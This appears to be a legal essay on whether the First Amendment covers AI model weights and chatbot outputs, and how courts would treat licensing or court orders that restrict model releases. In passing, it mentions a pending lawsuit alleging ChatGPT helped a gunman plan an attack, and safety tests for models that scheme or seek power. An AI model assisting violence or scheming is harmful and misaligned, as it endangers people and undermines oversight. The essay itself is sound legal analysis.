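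Even then, a court might treat the file as a specimen. A biologist who sends a colleague a virus sample to repeat an experiment still has to obey the rules on shipping viruses. The researcher could reply that weights are more like the virus's genetic sequence, which is only information and which scientists publish. That seems partly right, but weights are easier to use, since running them takes suitable hardware and some free software, while turning a sequence into a virus takes a laboratory and a lot of skill.

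#### Object code and the piano roll

*Corley* is the most useful precedent for the researchers because it extended First Amendment coverage to object code that programmers share with each other. Rozenshtein writes that the trial judge in *Bernstein* treated the transmission of object code as protected expression and that courts have avoided doing so since, but that claim is hard to reconcile with *Corley*.

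CDT relies on a different part of the opinion. The court remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English, and would be no harder to understand than Sanskrit is for people who don't know it. But anyone who decodes such a novel recovers its author's words, while weights contain no original text to recover, apart from passages the model has memorised. *Corley* supports a speech claim by someone who gives weights to a person able to learn from them, but the remark about the novel doesn't extend that support to others who share weights.

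Chilson and Whitehair (2024) defend the trial judge's ruling outright in *Public Interest Comment*, a submission to NTIA for the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit. The judge had compared object code to a player piano roll, which directs the instrument rather than a musician and is "no less protected for being wholly functional". Chilson and Whitehair say that weights direct a computer in the same way. They also quote the judge's observation that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are functional but still speech.

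People read recipes, though, so those examples don't apply to weights. The piano roll is a better comparison, but it always plays the same piece, which somebody composed. A model's text varies with the prompt, so in that respect the model is more like the piano.

#### Information as speech

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* seems to offer the simplest argument that model weights are speech. If creating and spreading information is speech, as the Supreme Court wrote there, a file of numbers derived from human writing would seem to qualify whether or not anyone can read it. Taken literally, though, the Court's statement would also cover ransomware. Krause noted that the Court had only called this a "strong argument" about the prescription records in the case. Those records also differed from weights because drug companies' sales staff could read them to learn what each doctor prescribed.

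Rozenshtein considers a narrower version of the argument, that weights are scientific data. A seismograph's raw output is data even though it is just as unilluminating to look at, and weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. He answers that people chiefly use weights to instruct a computer, not to describe anything. That is a fair account of most users, but not of interpretability researchers, who use weights to describe how a model works.

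The holding in *Sorrell* may help publishers of model weights more than what the Court said about information, because the state's motive was enough to defeat its law whether or not the records were speech. By the same reasoning, a state that banned only the weights of models whose political answers it disliked would probably lose even if weights are not speech.

### One file, three releases

The Third Circuit's five considerations allow more definite answers in particular cases. Suppose a university laboratory trains a language model, and a statute forbids anyone to distribute the weights without a permit because of what the model can do. The laboratory wants to distribute the same file in three ways. It wants to post the weights on a public website with a paper and the training code, send them to interpretability researchers elsewhere who doubt one of its findings, and sell a copy to an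 insurance company that will run the model on its own servers to summarise claims and never inspect the weights.

| | Posted with paper and code | Shared between researchers | Sold to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers, neither source nor object code | The same | The same |
| Use in context | Some readers test the paper's claims; most run the model | Researchers measure and alter the weights | Servers run the model |
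| Who communicates with whom | Laboratory with the public, and with computers | Researcher with researcher | Seller with computers |
| Purpose | Support a finding and supply a working model | Test an idea about how the model works | Summarise claims |
| What it communicates | Evidence for the paper | Evidence for or against the finding | Nothing the insurer looks for |
| Does the First Amendment cover it? | Uncertain | Probably | Probably not, as the seller's speech |

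The answers differ because who receives the file and what they do with it change, while the file itself stays technically the same. On Krause's approach, then, a court would have to ask about a particular use before ruling on whether weights are speech.

The exchange of weights between researchers has the best claim to being speech. As in *Corley*, both sender and recipient understand the subject, and the recipients will study the weights themselves. The laboratory would still need to plead in detail what its colleagues do with the weights and what they expect to learn, because the gun-file publishers lost by offering only general statements. The government's best reply would be that the scientists exchange ideas in papers and emails, and the file is just the thing they are discussing.

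The sale to the insurer resembles *Vartuli*, where customers mechanically followed the software's trading signals. The insurer would also depend on the model's summaries much as pilots depend on the charts that Krause compared to code. The summaries differ from a compass bearing because the insurer's employees read them, but that argument is again about the model's outputs.

Public posting is the hardest kind of release to classify and the one that most worries governments. The choice between Krause's two formulations matters here. If the First Amendment excludes only purely functional code, the laboratory should win on coverage, because some readers will use the weights to test the paper. If the laboratory must show that the particular use burdened by the law involves expressing ideas, the parties will disagree about what that use is. The laboratory will say that the permit rule stops it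 from publishing its evidence. The government will say that the laboratory can still publish the paper and the code, and that the rule only stops it from supplying a working model.

A judge could reasonably ask whether readers need the weights to assess the paper. If the laboratory reports that a new training method works better, the code and a table of results may be enough, although retraining a large model to check the result could cost more than most universities can pay. If the paper claims that one part of this model stores a certain kind of fact, nobody can check the claim without the weights. Some such test seems necessary, because otherwise any company could turn a product into speech by attaching a short technical report.

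### What coverage would be worth

A laboratory that proved the First Amendment covers model weights could still lose, as Corley did after the court accepted that computer code was speech. Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would apply to someone who distributes weights to protest against AI regulation, but thinks the government would still win if it met the *O'Brien* test.

The government would want courts to apply that same intermediate test to every release. It would argue that it objects only to what a model can do, and would compare its rule to the law upheld in *Corley*. The comparison is close for some abilities. For example, if a rule forbids releasing the weights of any model that can break into computer networks unaided, the harm it addresses occurs when one machine acts on another, without anyone having to read anything. A court that followed *Corley* would probably call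 that rule content-neutral.

Now suppose the rule covers models that can explain how to make a pathogen. The harm occurs only if a person reads the explanation and understands it. To apply the rule, an official has to question the model and judge the content of its answers. Of two models with the same size and design, the official would block only the one whose instructions work, so the rule looks content-based. Chilson and Whitehair similarly say that strict scrutiny would apply to any requirement that developers condition a model, before release, to respond as the government prefers.

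The Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a statute that prohibited giving terrorist groups training or expert advice. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct. The Court held that, as applied to the plaintiffs, it regulated speech, because it barred them from speaking to the groups if they would pass on specialised knowledge. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*, but still upheld the statute.

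The government could argue that a rule on weights differs from a ban on publishing dangerous instructions, because people remain free to write and publish the instructions themselves and because weights contain no readable instructions. But the second argument is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule. If weights only make machines act and convey nothing to people, it is odd to ban them for the knowledge they convey. Publishers have the opposite problem. To show that the rule is content-based, they have to argue that anyone who asks can get working instructions for a pathogen from their file, an admission their lawyers would want to avoid.

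The content-based argument therefore seems strong for rules about dangerous knowledge and weak for rules about what models do to other machines. If a statute listed both kinds of ability, courts might apply a different test to each.

Legislators could try to avoid the problem by regulating models according to the amount of computation used to train them, a measure that does not refer to subject matter. CDT objects that the number of arithmetic operations in training does not clearly correlate with any specific risk. A computation-based rule would be more likely to get intermediate scrutiny, but it would also cover many harmless models, and a court might find it too broad even under that test. A rule based on tests for dangerous knowledge would target the danger more precisely but would invite strict scrutiny.

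## Does restricting a model restrict its users' speech?

Most people who would notice a ban on a model use it through a website to draft letters, look things up or write programs, and have never handled its weights. A lawsuit on their behalf could claim that the model's answers are the developer's speech, that they are the user's own speech made with a tool, or that users have a right to receive them whoever the speaker is. A government can defeat one of these claims and still lose on another.

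### Whose speech is an answer?

Salib argues in a 2024 law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, that a chatbot's answers are nobody's protected speech. He teaches law in Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. He writes that a video game designer can tell a story through software, but a developer builds a chatbot so that it can produce almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject. He compares developers to parents, who don't speak through their children. The answers aren't the user's speech either, he argues, because the user asks a question to get something new. He adds that models have no constitutional rights, and that a company's speech rights come only from the people behind it.

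This argument works well for ordinary answers. In Salib's example, somebody asks a chatbot for its favourite number, and hardly any of the possible replies would match the developers' choice. The argument works less well when developers have deliberately trained a model to handle arguments about abortion in a particular way. Barthold, writing for the think tank TechFreedom, treats such guardrails as editorial choices, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies select posts. Users can also adopt a model's answer as their own speech. Someone who has a model turn her notes into a newspaper column and signs it is speaking, much as a politician is when reading a speechwriter's text.

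Another argument for protecting developers is that a language model is itself pure speech. Paradis (2024) makes this argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reasoning that a model's training data are all speech and that people used judgment in choosing them. He notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC. He sets aside the question of outputs as mostly theoretical and concludes that laws aimed at a language model's size, development or distribution must pass strict scrutiny.

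That conclusion does not yet follow, because a limit on the size of every model would treat the Fox and MSNBC models alike, so a court could call it content-neutral and apply only intermediate scrutiny. Paradis would have a much stronger case against a law that permitted only one of the two models.

Salib's larger concern is the effect on safety law if courts disagree with him. He expects effective rules to limit dangerous outputs broadly and early, but if outputs are protected speech, those rules might have to satisfy strict scrutiny or the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that test, government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A rule that applied only once someone was about to release a pathogen would be of little use.

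But this is a reason to hope that outputs are unprotected, not evidence that they are. Governments may also lose less often under demanding tests than this argument implies. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, for example, the government won under a stricter test than *O'Brien*'s.

### The right to receive information

Salib and Barthold agree that users have some First Amendment interest in receiving a model's answers. They disagree about how strong it is.

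In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the *Peking Review* from China. A federal law let the post office withhold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Supreme Court held that this requirement violated the addressee's First Amendment rights, and it did not need to decide whether the editors in China had any. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, and still has rights as a reader even if Salib is right that the chatbot's answer has no speaker with rights.

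*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) helps users less than its language suggests. Officers looking for evidence of illegal bookmaking in Robert Stanley's home found three pornographic films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Court overturned the conviction and said that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas". Barthold concedes that the Court also relied on the privacy of the home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court refused to extend *Stanley* to a right to distribute obscene material. *Stanley* would therefore give a stronger argument to someone prosecuted by a state for running a downloaded model on her own computer than to someone who wanted a company to keep offering a model.

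Pressure on a supplier can also burden readers' rights. A government might argue that people have a right only to whatever suppliers may lawfully provide, and Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) in reply. In that case, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A bookseller who faced that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would lose lawful ones.

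Salib would still give listeners weaker protection than speakers. *Lamont* offers little support for that when officials single out ideas they dislike, since the law there only required people to return a postcard and the Court still struck it down. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which Barthold sets aside as "a wash", offers more. American academics wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, in person. The Court recognised their right to receive his ideas, but let the government keep him out because it had given a legitimate reason, which the judges would not investigate further. The government's broad power over immigration explains much of that deference, and a state that bans a chatbot would not have that power.

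### What courts have ruled so far

The first notable ruling on chatbot outputs came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued a chatbot's developer after her teenage son talked with the chatbot and later died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused. As Courthouse News reported, she faulted the company for listing other media that the First Amendment protects without explaining how its chatbot resembled them, and she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

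The Free Speech Center notes that Conway limited this remark to "this stage" of the case, though many people took it to mean that outputs are not speech. Conway also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output. The two parts of the ruling are consistent if one reads *Lamont* as protecting readers whoever the speaker is. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory, a criticism with some merit. The case later settled. It also concerned compensation for harm, so it gives only indirect guidance on orders that withhold a model.

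A lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" comes closer, because that law removes an ability from AI tools. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law bars software developers and website operators from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026.

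Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September. He relied mainly on xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider a challenger's chances before granting such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it does not show which argument persuaded the judges.

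The parties also disagree about who may assert users' speech interests. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any speech interest belongs to the users and that xAI can't assert it. xAI prohibits nudification, bans people who attempt it and has sued some of them, so its interests conflict with theirs. That is a good point against xAI, but a developer that wanted to restore a whole withdrawn model would have no such conflict with its customers. Customers can also sue in their own names, as in the customer lawsuit over Fable 5.

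Social media companies have had little success with the same two claims. TikTok, Meta and YouTube argued that California's limits on personalised feeds burdened their users' speech as well as their own, but in August 2026 a federal judge refused to stop the state from enforcing the limits against them (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Feeds mostly arrange posts that people made, so the decision is at best an analogy for models.

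### Ink, paper and TikTok

The best precedent for the tool claim is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), a tax case. Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only a few publishers owed anything, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down without finding that legislators had meant to punish anyone. It reasoned that a special tax on the press gives government a way to threaten it, and that Minnesota could have raised the money through a general tax.

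Ink is not speech, so a user who relies on this case need not prove that a model or its answers are speech. She must show that she uses the model to produce her own speech and that the government has singled out such tools. The plaintiff was a newspaper publisher that bought ink, and no ink maker took part. Minnesota now makes a similar point against xAI, arguing that the newspaper was itself speaking while xAI only supplies a tool. That distinction does not affect the users' claim.

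*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) supports the government's side. New York tried to close an adult bookshop under a public health law because of prostitution on the premises. The Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the law applied to any building and the owner could sell books elsewhere. By analogy, a law against supplying any product that breaks into computer networks could take a model off the market without raising much of a speech problem, but a special burden on language models would look more like the ink tax.

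*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful case for a government that wants to cut off a popular service. About 170 million Americans used TikTok when Congress barred American companies from distributing or hosting it unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The company and people who posted videos on TikTok sued. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, keeping China from collecting sensitive data about Americans, was unrelated to the content of the videos.

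The justices unanimously held that the law passed that test, and the number of people who would lose the app did not lead them to apply a stricter one. But they stressed that the ruling was narrow.

The data argument would easily apply to a chatbot that a Chinese company hosts, because users send it their questions. It would not justify banning that company's open-weight models, since people can run them on their own machines without sending anything to China. It also applies poorly to a model that officials fear because of what it can tell people. TikTok's users could have kept the app if ByteDance had sold it, but a new owner would not make a dangerous model safer.

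### When other models remain

A government can argue that people who lose access to one model can use another. How much this argument helps depends on the claim being brought. It helps very little against a developer that claims the answers as its own speech, because the availability of other newspapers in Minneapolis did not justify the injunction against the *Saturday Press*. It helps only slightly more against a claim based on the right to receive information, because Lamont won even though he could have received his magazine by returning a card.

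Substitutes matter most for the tool claim, since a writer who loses one word processor can usually write the same thing with another. Minnesota's lawyers rely on a later decision in *Green*, the D.C. Circuit case about breaking the encryption on DVDs. The plaintiffs imagined a teacher who wanted to decrypt a film to show extracts in class, and the court replied that she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. Minnesota's lawyers similarly argue that anyone who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician can make it in Photoshop.

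Even if people can still use Photoshop, the restriction burdens the speech of those who can't draw or edit images. Minnesota's law exempts images to which a human creator has applied substantial technical or artistic skill, so people with those skills keep a form of satire that everyone else loses. A court might still find that burden acceptable.

The substitution argument is also weaker for a rule about capabilities than for an order against one company. If officials withdraw a model because of something it can do, they will have the same reason to withdraw every other model that can do it. If they did, users would have only models that lack the ability. This would hardly affect someone drafting a letter, but a scientist who needed the ability for lawful work would have no substitute.

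### One ability or the whole model

Blocking one ability restricts users far less than withdrawing a whole model. According to the state, xAI admits that it can selectively switch off the features at issue, and the ban leaves its customers free to restore family photographs or make colouring pages. A court that orders a general-purpose model offline takes away those harmless uses along with any dangerous ones.

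Yet the narrow rule may face the harder test, because officials have to define the restricted ability by what it produces. Minnesota's law covers an image only if it shows a particular thing about an identifiable person, which makes it hard to accept the state's claim that it regulates a tool's features and not content.

The state may still win, since the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of children or obscenity, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a law against distributing intimate images without consent. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that the law is probably easier to defend than California's restrictions on election deepfakes, which a court largely blocked because they covered political speech. The law is harder to defend in marginal cases. Minnesota's lawyers accept that the ban covers a realistic picture that puts a fully clothed man into a Speedo.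 xAI also objects that it would be liable even when users break its rules without its knowledge, a complaint similar to the bookseller's in *Smith*. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that the company had altered the product in the state before the judge ruled.

A law requiring models to refuse help with designing pathogens would probably face strict scrutiny. Most of the people refused would be students and scientists, some of them working on vaccines. But the government's interest is about as compelling as any, and a rule limited to a few critical design steps might well be the least restrictive way to serve it.

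A ban on the whole model would be much harder to justify if the developer could block those steps. The government's best answer would be that blocks fail. xAI prohibited nudification but, according to the state's summary of its complaint, still suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. A failure rate that is tolerable for some outputs might not be for a pathogen, so the constitutional question would depend partly on how well the safeguards had worked in testing.

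Governments might hope to avoid these tests by invoking the exception for speech integral to crime. The exception comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed a Kansas City ice company to make it agree to stop selling to non-union pedlars. That agreement would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect picketing that was an integral part of the offence. The same reasoning explains why someone who hires a killer can't claim free speech as a defence.

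Paradis notes that appeals courts have given governments considerable room to punish people for spreading instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. He thinks a law against AI systems generating such instructions would have support in existing doctrine. That support is limited because intent often matters in these cases. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers had conceded, for that stage of the lawsuit, that it meant to help murderers. An AI developer normally has no such intent, and its model may give the same explanation to a toxicology student and a poisoner.

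The exception applies more easily to a single conversation than to a general capability. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a widow's pending suit, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. A state could probably forbid companies to let their models knowingly assist someone who has announced such a plan. But most people who ask how a pathogen spreads have no crime in mind, so a state that forbade companies to let their models answer anyone's questions on the subject would have to defend the law as a restriction on protected speech.

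## When may a government require permission before publication or release?

A government can restrain speech in advance by asking a judge for an order against one publisher, or by requiring everyone in some category to get a licence first. Under American law, a government that wants an order must prove an extraordinary harm, while one that runs a licensing scheme must decide quickly, under clear standards, and let a judge review its decisions. These rules apply only if the First Amendment covers what is being restrained. If courts held that model weights aren't speech, a legislature could license their release much as it licenses aircraft, and the rules would matter mainly for research and model outputs.

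### Court orders

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam, now known as the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration went to court to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers, four days after hearing argument. The Court's brief joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The justices disagreed in separate opinions about what would have met that burden.

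Justices Black and Douglas thought no court could ever stop a newspaper from publishing news. Justice Brennan would have allowed it only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He complained that officials had argued throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm, and he considered even the temporary orders in the case unlawful.

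Justice Stewart wrote the test that lawyers now quote. He believed the executive was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher cite this as the opinion of the whole Court, though only Justice White joined it. It still works as the test because Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded at least as much, so five justices would have voted against an order that failed it.

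The test is hard to meet for a model. Nearly all the harm from a release depends on what other people later do with the model, so the harm is seldom direct and can seldom be predicted with certainty. The requirement that the harm be irreparable is easier to meet, at least for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

White was confident that publishing the documents would do substantial damage. He still voted against the injunction, partly because Congress had never authorised one, and he warned that the newspapers might face prosecution afterwards. His opinion left open the possibility that a court could grant an injunction if a statute authorised it.

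#### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tried to use that opening eight years later. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of atomic weapons no matter who produces the data, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". The Act also lets the government seek an injunction.

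In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in western Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon at the time, some 26 years after the first American test.

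Warren reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly infringed the magazine's important freedoms, but nobody could correct a nuclear war that he might help bring about by wrongly ruling against the government. He also saw no reason why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy. He wrote that the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case was that Congress had passed a specific statute.

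Warren said that the evidence met Stewart's test, but his own findings make that hard to accept. Help that might speed up a foreign weapons programme by some unknown amount is neither certain nor immediate. His reasoning is closer to Learned Hand's formula, in which the gravity of a harm can make up for its improbability. A government defending a ban on a dangerous model would want judges to reason as Warren did. The drawback is that officials would then have to prove less when they described a worse disaster.

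Warren's order lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes how it ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article appeared that November.

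No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is not binding precedent. Whether a similar order would work for AI depends on what officials want to withhold. Outsiders could reconstruct the hydrogen bomb design because it was an idea, and they could do the same with a training method. They could not work out a company's model weights by reasoning, so an order against the company would keep those weights secret, though a rival might release an equally capable model.

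European law is less hostile to prior restraints in principle, but it also depends on whether the information is already public. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, while allowing restrictions that a democratic society needs for purposes such as national security. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights considered orders that kept two newspapers from reporting allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. The court held that Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for the most careful scrutiny, especially for news, which quickly loses its value. By a narrow majority, it accepted the orders for roughly the first year. It held unanimously that Britain had violated Article 10 by keeping them in force after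 the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987. A European government that banned a model would have similar difficulty justifying the ban once people could download a comparable model from abroad.

### Licences

Maryland once required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a Board of Censors, which rejected films it found obscene or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime. A Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him although it admitted that the board would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction and allowed him to challenge the whole licensing scheme even though he had never applied for a licence.

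The board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor could not show it until he had sued and won, which took six months in the only reported case that gave the timing. Brennan, writing for the Court, reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, which supported Brennan's reasoning.

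The Court did not abolish film censorship. It required three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Brennan declined to set an exact time limit for review, and suggested that distributors might submit films well before opening night. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court (1968) rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for administrative review of a film and did not guarantee a prompt court ruling.

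The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* are less useful to an AI regulator than they look, because they were designed to separate protected speech from unprotected speech. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so a film board that acts quickly and proves its case suppresses nothing the Constitution protects. Brennan himself wrote in a footnote in the Pentagon Papers case that the film cases had no bearing on government efforts to stop speech that everyone agreed was protected. A model's explanation of how a virus spreads is not obscene and does not usually fall into any other unprotected category, so a licensing agency could follow every step in *Freedman* and still have no lawful reason to refuse permission.

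#### The mayor and the newspaper boxes

The standards for granting a permit matter as much as the speed of the decision. Lakewood, a Cleveland suburb, let its mayor issue annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 4–3, that the ordinance gave the mayor too much discretion.

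Brennan was partly concerned about censorship that leaves no evidence. A newspaper that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may endorse him or go easy on him without his ever refusing a permit, which would leave nothing to challenge in court. If he did refuse one, a judge without written standards could hardly tell a legitimate refusal from revenge. The city argued that because it could ban the boxes altogether, it could permit only some of them. The majority rejected that argument because a total ban treats all newspapers alike, whereas a mayor with unlimited discretion can choose among them.

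This rule, which the Ninth Circuit applied in its withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, covers only licences closely connected with expression. If it applied to AI, the same danger would arise. A company that releases several models a year would depend on its regulator more than the *Plain Dealer* depended on the mayor, and AI companies also comment publicly on how governments should regulate them.

#### Permits that ignore the message

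Chicago requires a permit for any event in a public park with more than fifty people. The Park District granted some permits for rallies to legalise marijuana and refused others, and the organisers argued that it should have to go to court whenever it refused one. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that the strict film-licensing procedure did not apply, because none of the thirteen grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say, and large picnics and football matches needed permits too.

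Justice Scalia wrote that even a content-neutral scheme must give officials adequate standards and applicants effective review in court. The Park District's scheme passed because it required officials to decide within 28 days, explain refusals in writing and refuse only on the listed grounds. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they conclude that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards.

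An agency regulating AI might also struggle to rely on the decision. Two rallies can't use the same lawn at once, so a city has to allocate space in its parks. A company that posts model weights on its own website takes up no space that others need, so a court may see less reason to relax the usual rules.

### Two proposals for AI

Mark and Scher analyse both kinds of restraint because they consider two policies. The first, which they call approval regulation, would require a developer to satisfy an agency before training a powerful model, releasing its weights or offering hosted access. Their examples are the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and then its production, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. The second policy, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, would let agencies classify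 AI research, including work by people outside government.

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law for either. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political significance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher read that act as a way to secure defence supplies, not to keep products off the market. A new law would also answer White's objection in the Pentagon Papers case.

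They defend licensing by arguing that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power, and not for opinions. Tests that do judge content would have to pass strict scrutiny. To defend those, they rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Supreme Court did not require the government to prove that the terrorist groups planned an imminent attack.

That case supports their argument less than they suggest. They describe the government as trying to stop the training before it happened, but the statute made the training a crime rather than requiring permission for it, and the would-be trainers sued to find out whether they could be prosecuted. The decision shows that a government may punish speech based on an informed prediction about terrorism, but not that an official may block speech in advance on the same evidence.

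#### Why research is harder to restrict

Mark and Scher rightly accept that classifying research would be harder to defend than licensing releases. Whatever courts decide about model weights, a research paper consists of words and equations that people read, so the government could not win by denying that it is speech. The government would have to meet something like Stewart's test. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no demonstrated AI catastrophe comparable to the demonstrated effects of atomic bombs.

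Several steps also separate a published paper from a disaster. Suppose a professor finds a way to train models at half the cost. Someone else would have to read the paper, buy the computers, train a dangerous model and then misuse it. Other researchers may find the same method in the meantime. A statute would have to define which findings were secret, but a cheaper training method helps the makers of translation software as much as anyone planning an attack. The Atomic Energy Act at least covers only atomic weapons, the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy.

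Mark and Scher point out that stamping a paper "classified" restrains nobody until the government enforces the label. In the Pentagon Papers case, the restraint began when officials went to court. Their point holds for a newspaper willing to risk publishing, but a cautious university would probably treat the label as an order. And a professor who must wait for an agency to declassify her own work needs permission to publish, so classification would be a licensing scheme too. It would need the procedural safeguards as well as proof of extraordinary harm.

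Some findings might justify requiring permission before publication. If a paper set out a working attack on a cipher that banks use, thieves could use it the same day, without waiting for a long series of further advances by others. In *The Progressive*'s case, a scientists' group that included many Nobel laureates told Judge Warren that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, and urged the parties to settle them privately. That is sensible when the dispute concerns one paper and its author is willing, but a law that classified a whole field would also apply to unwilling authors.

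### A licensing statute, clause by clause

Suppose Congress passed the following act. Its threshold of 10^26 computational operations comes from the original New York bill, which also required that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

1. Nobody may release the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or offer hosted access to it, without a licence.
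2. The agency shall grant a licence if it finds the release safe and in the public interest.
3. The agency may attach any conditions it considers necessary.
4. The applicant must prove that the model is safe.
5. The agency shall decide within a reasonable time, and the applicant may not release the model until it does.
6. An applicant may appeal against a refusal to a federal court.
7. A licence lasts one year.

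Clause 1 looks content-neutral, because it is based on a count of arithmetic operations. But the agency would carry out clause 2 by questioning the model and judging its answers, so the act as a whole is closer to film censorship than to a park permit. "In the public interest" is also broad enough to let an official refuse a model because he dislikes the political views in its answers. Even if he never did so, developers would have a reason to adjust their models in advance. Clause 3 gives the agency almost exactly the power that the mayor of Lakewood had, and clause 7 requires developers to seek its approval again every year.

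The remaining clauses have the same flaws as Maryland's law. The developer carries the burden of proof, the agency has no deadline, and a developer who is refused permission must sue and wait however long the court takes. Because these flaws are procedural, a judge could strike the act down without needing to understand AI.

A better draft would keep the threshold but use it only to decide which models the agency examines.

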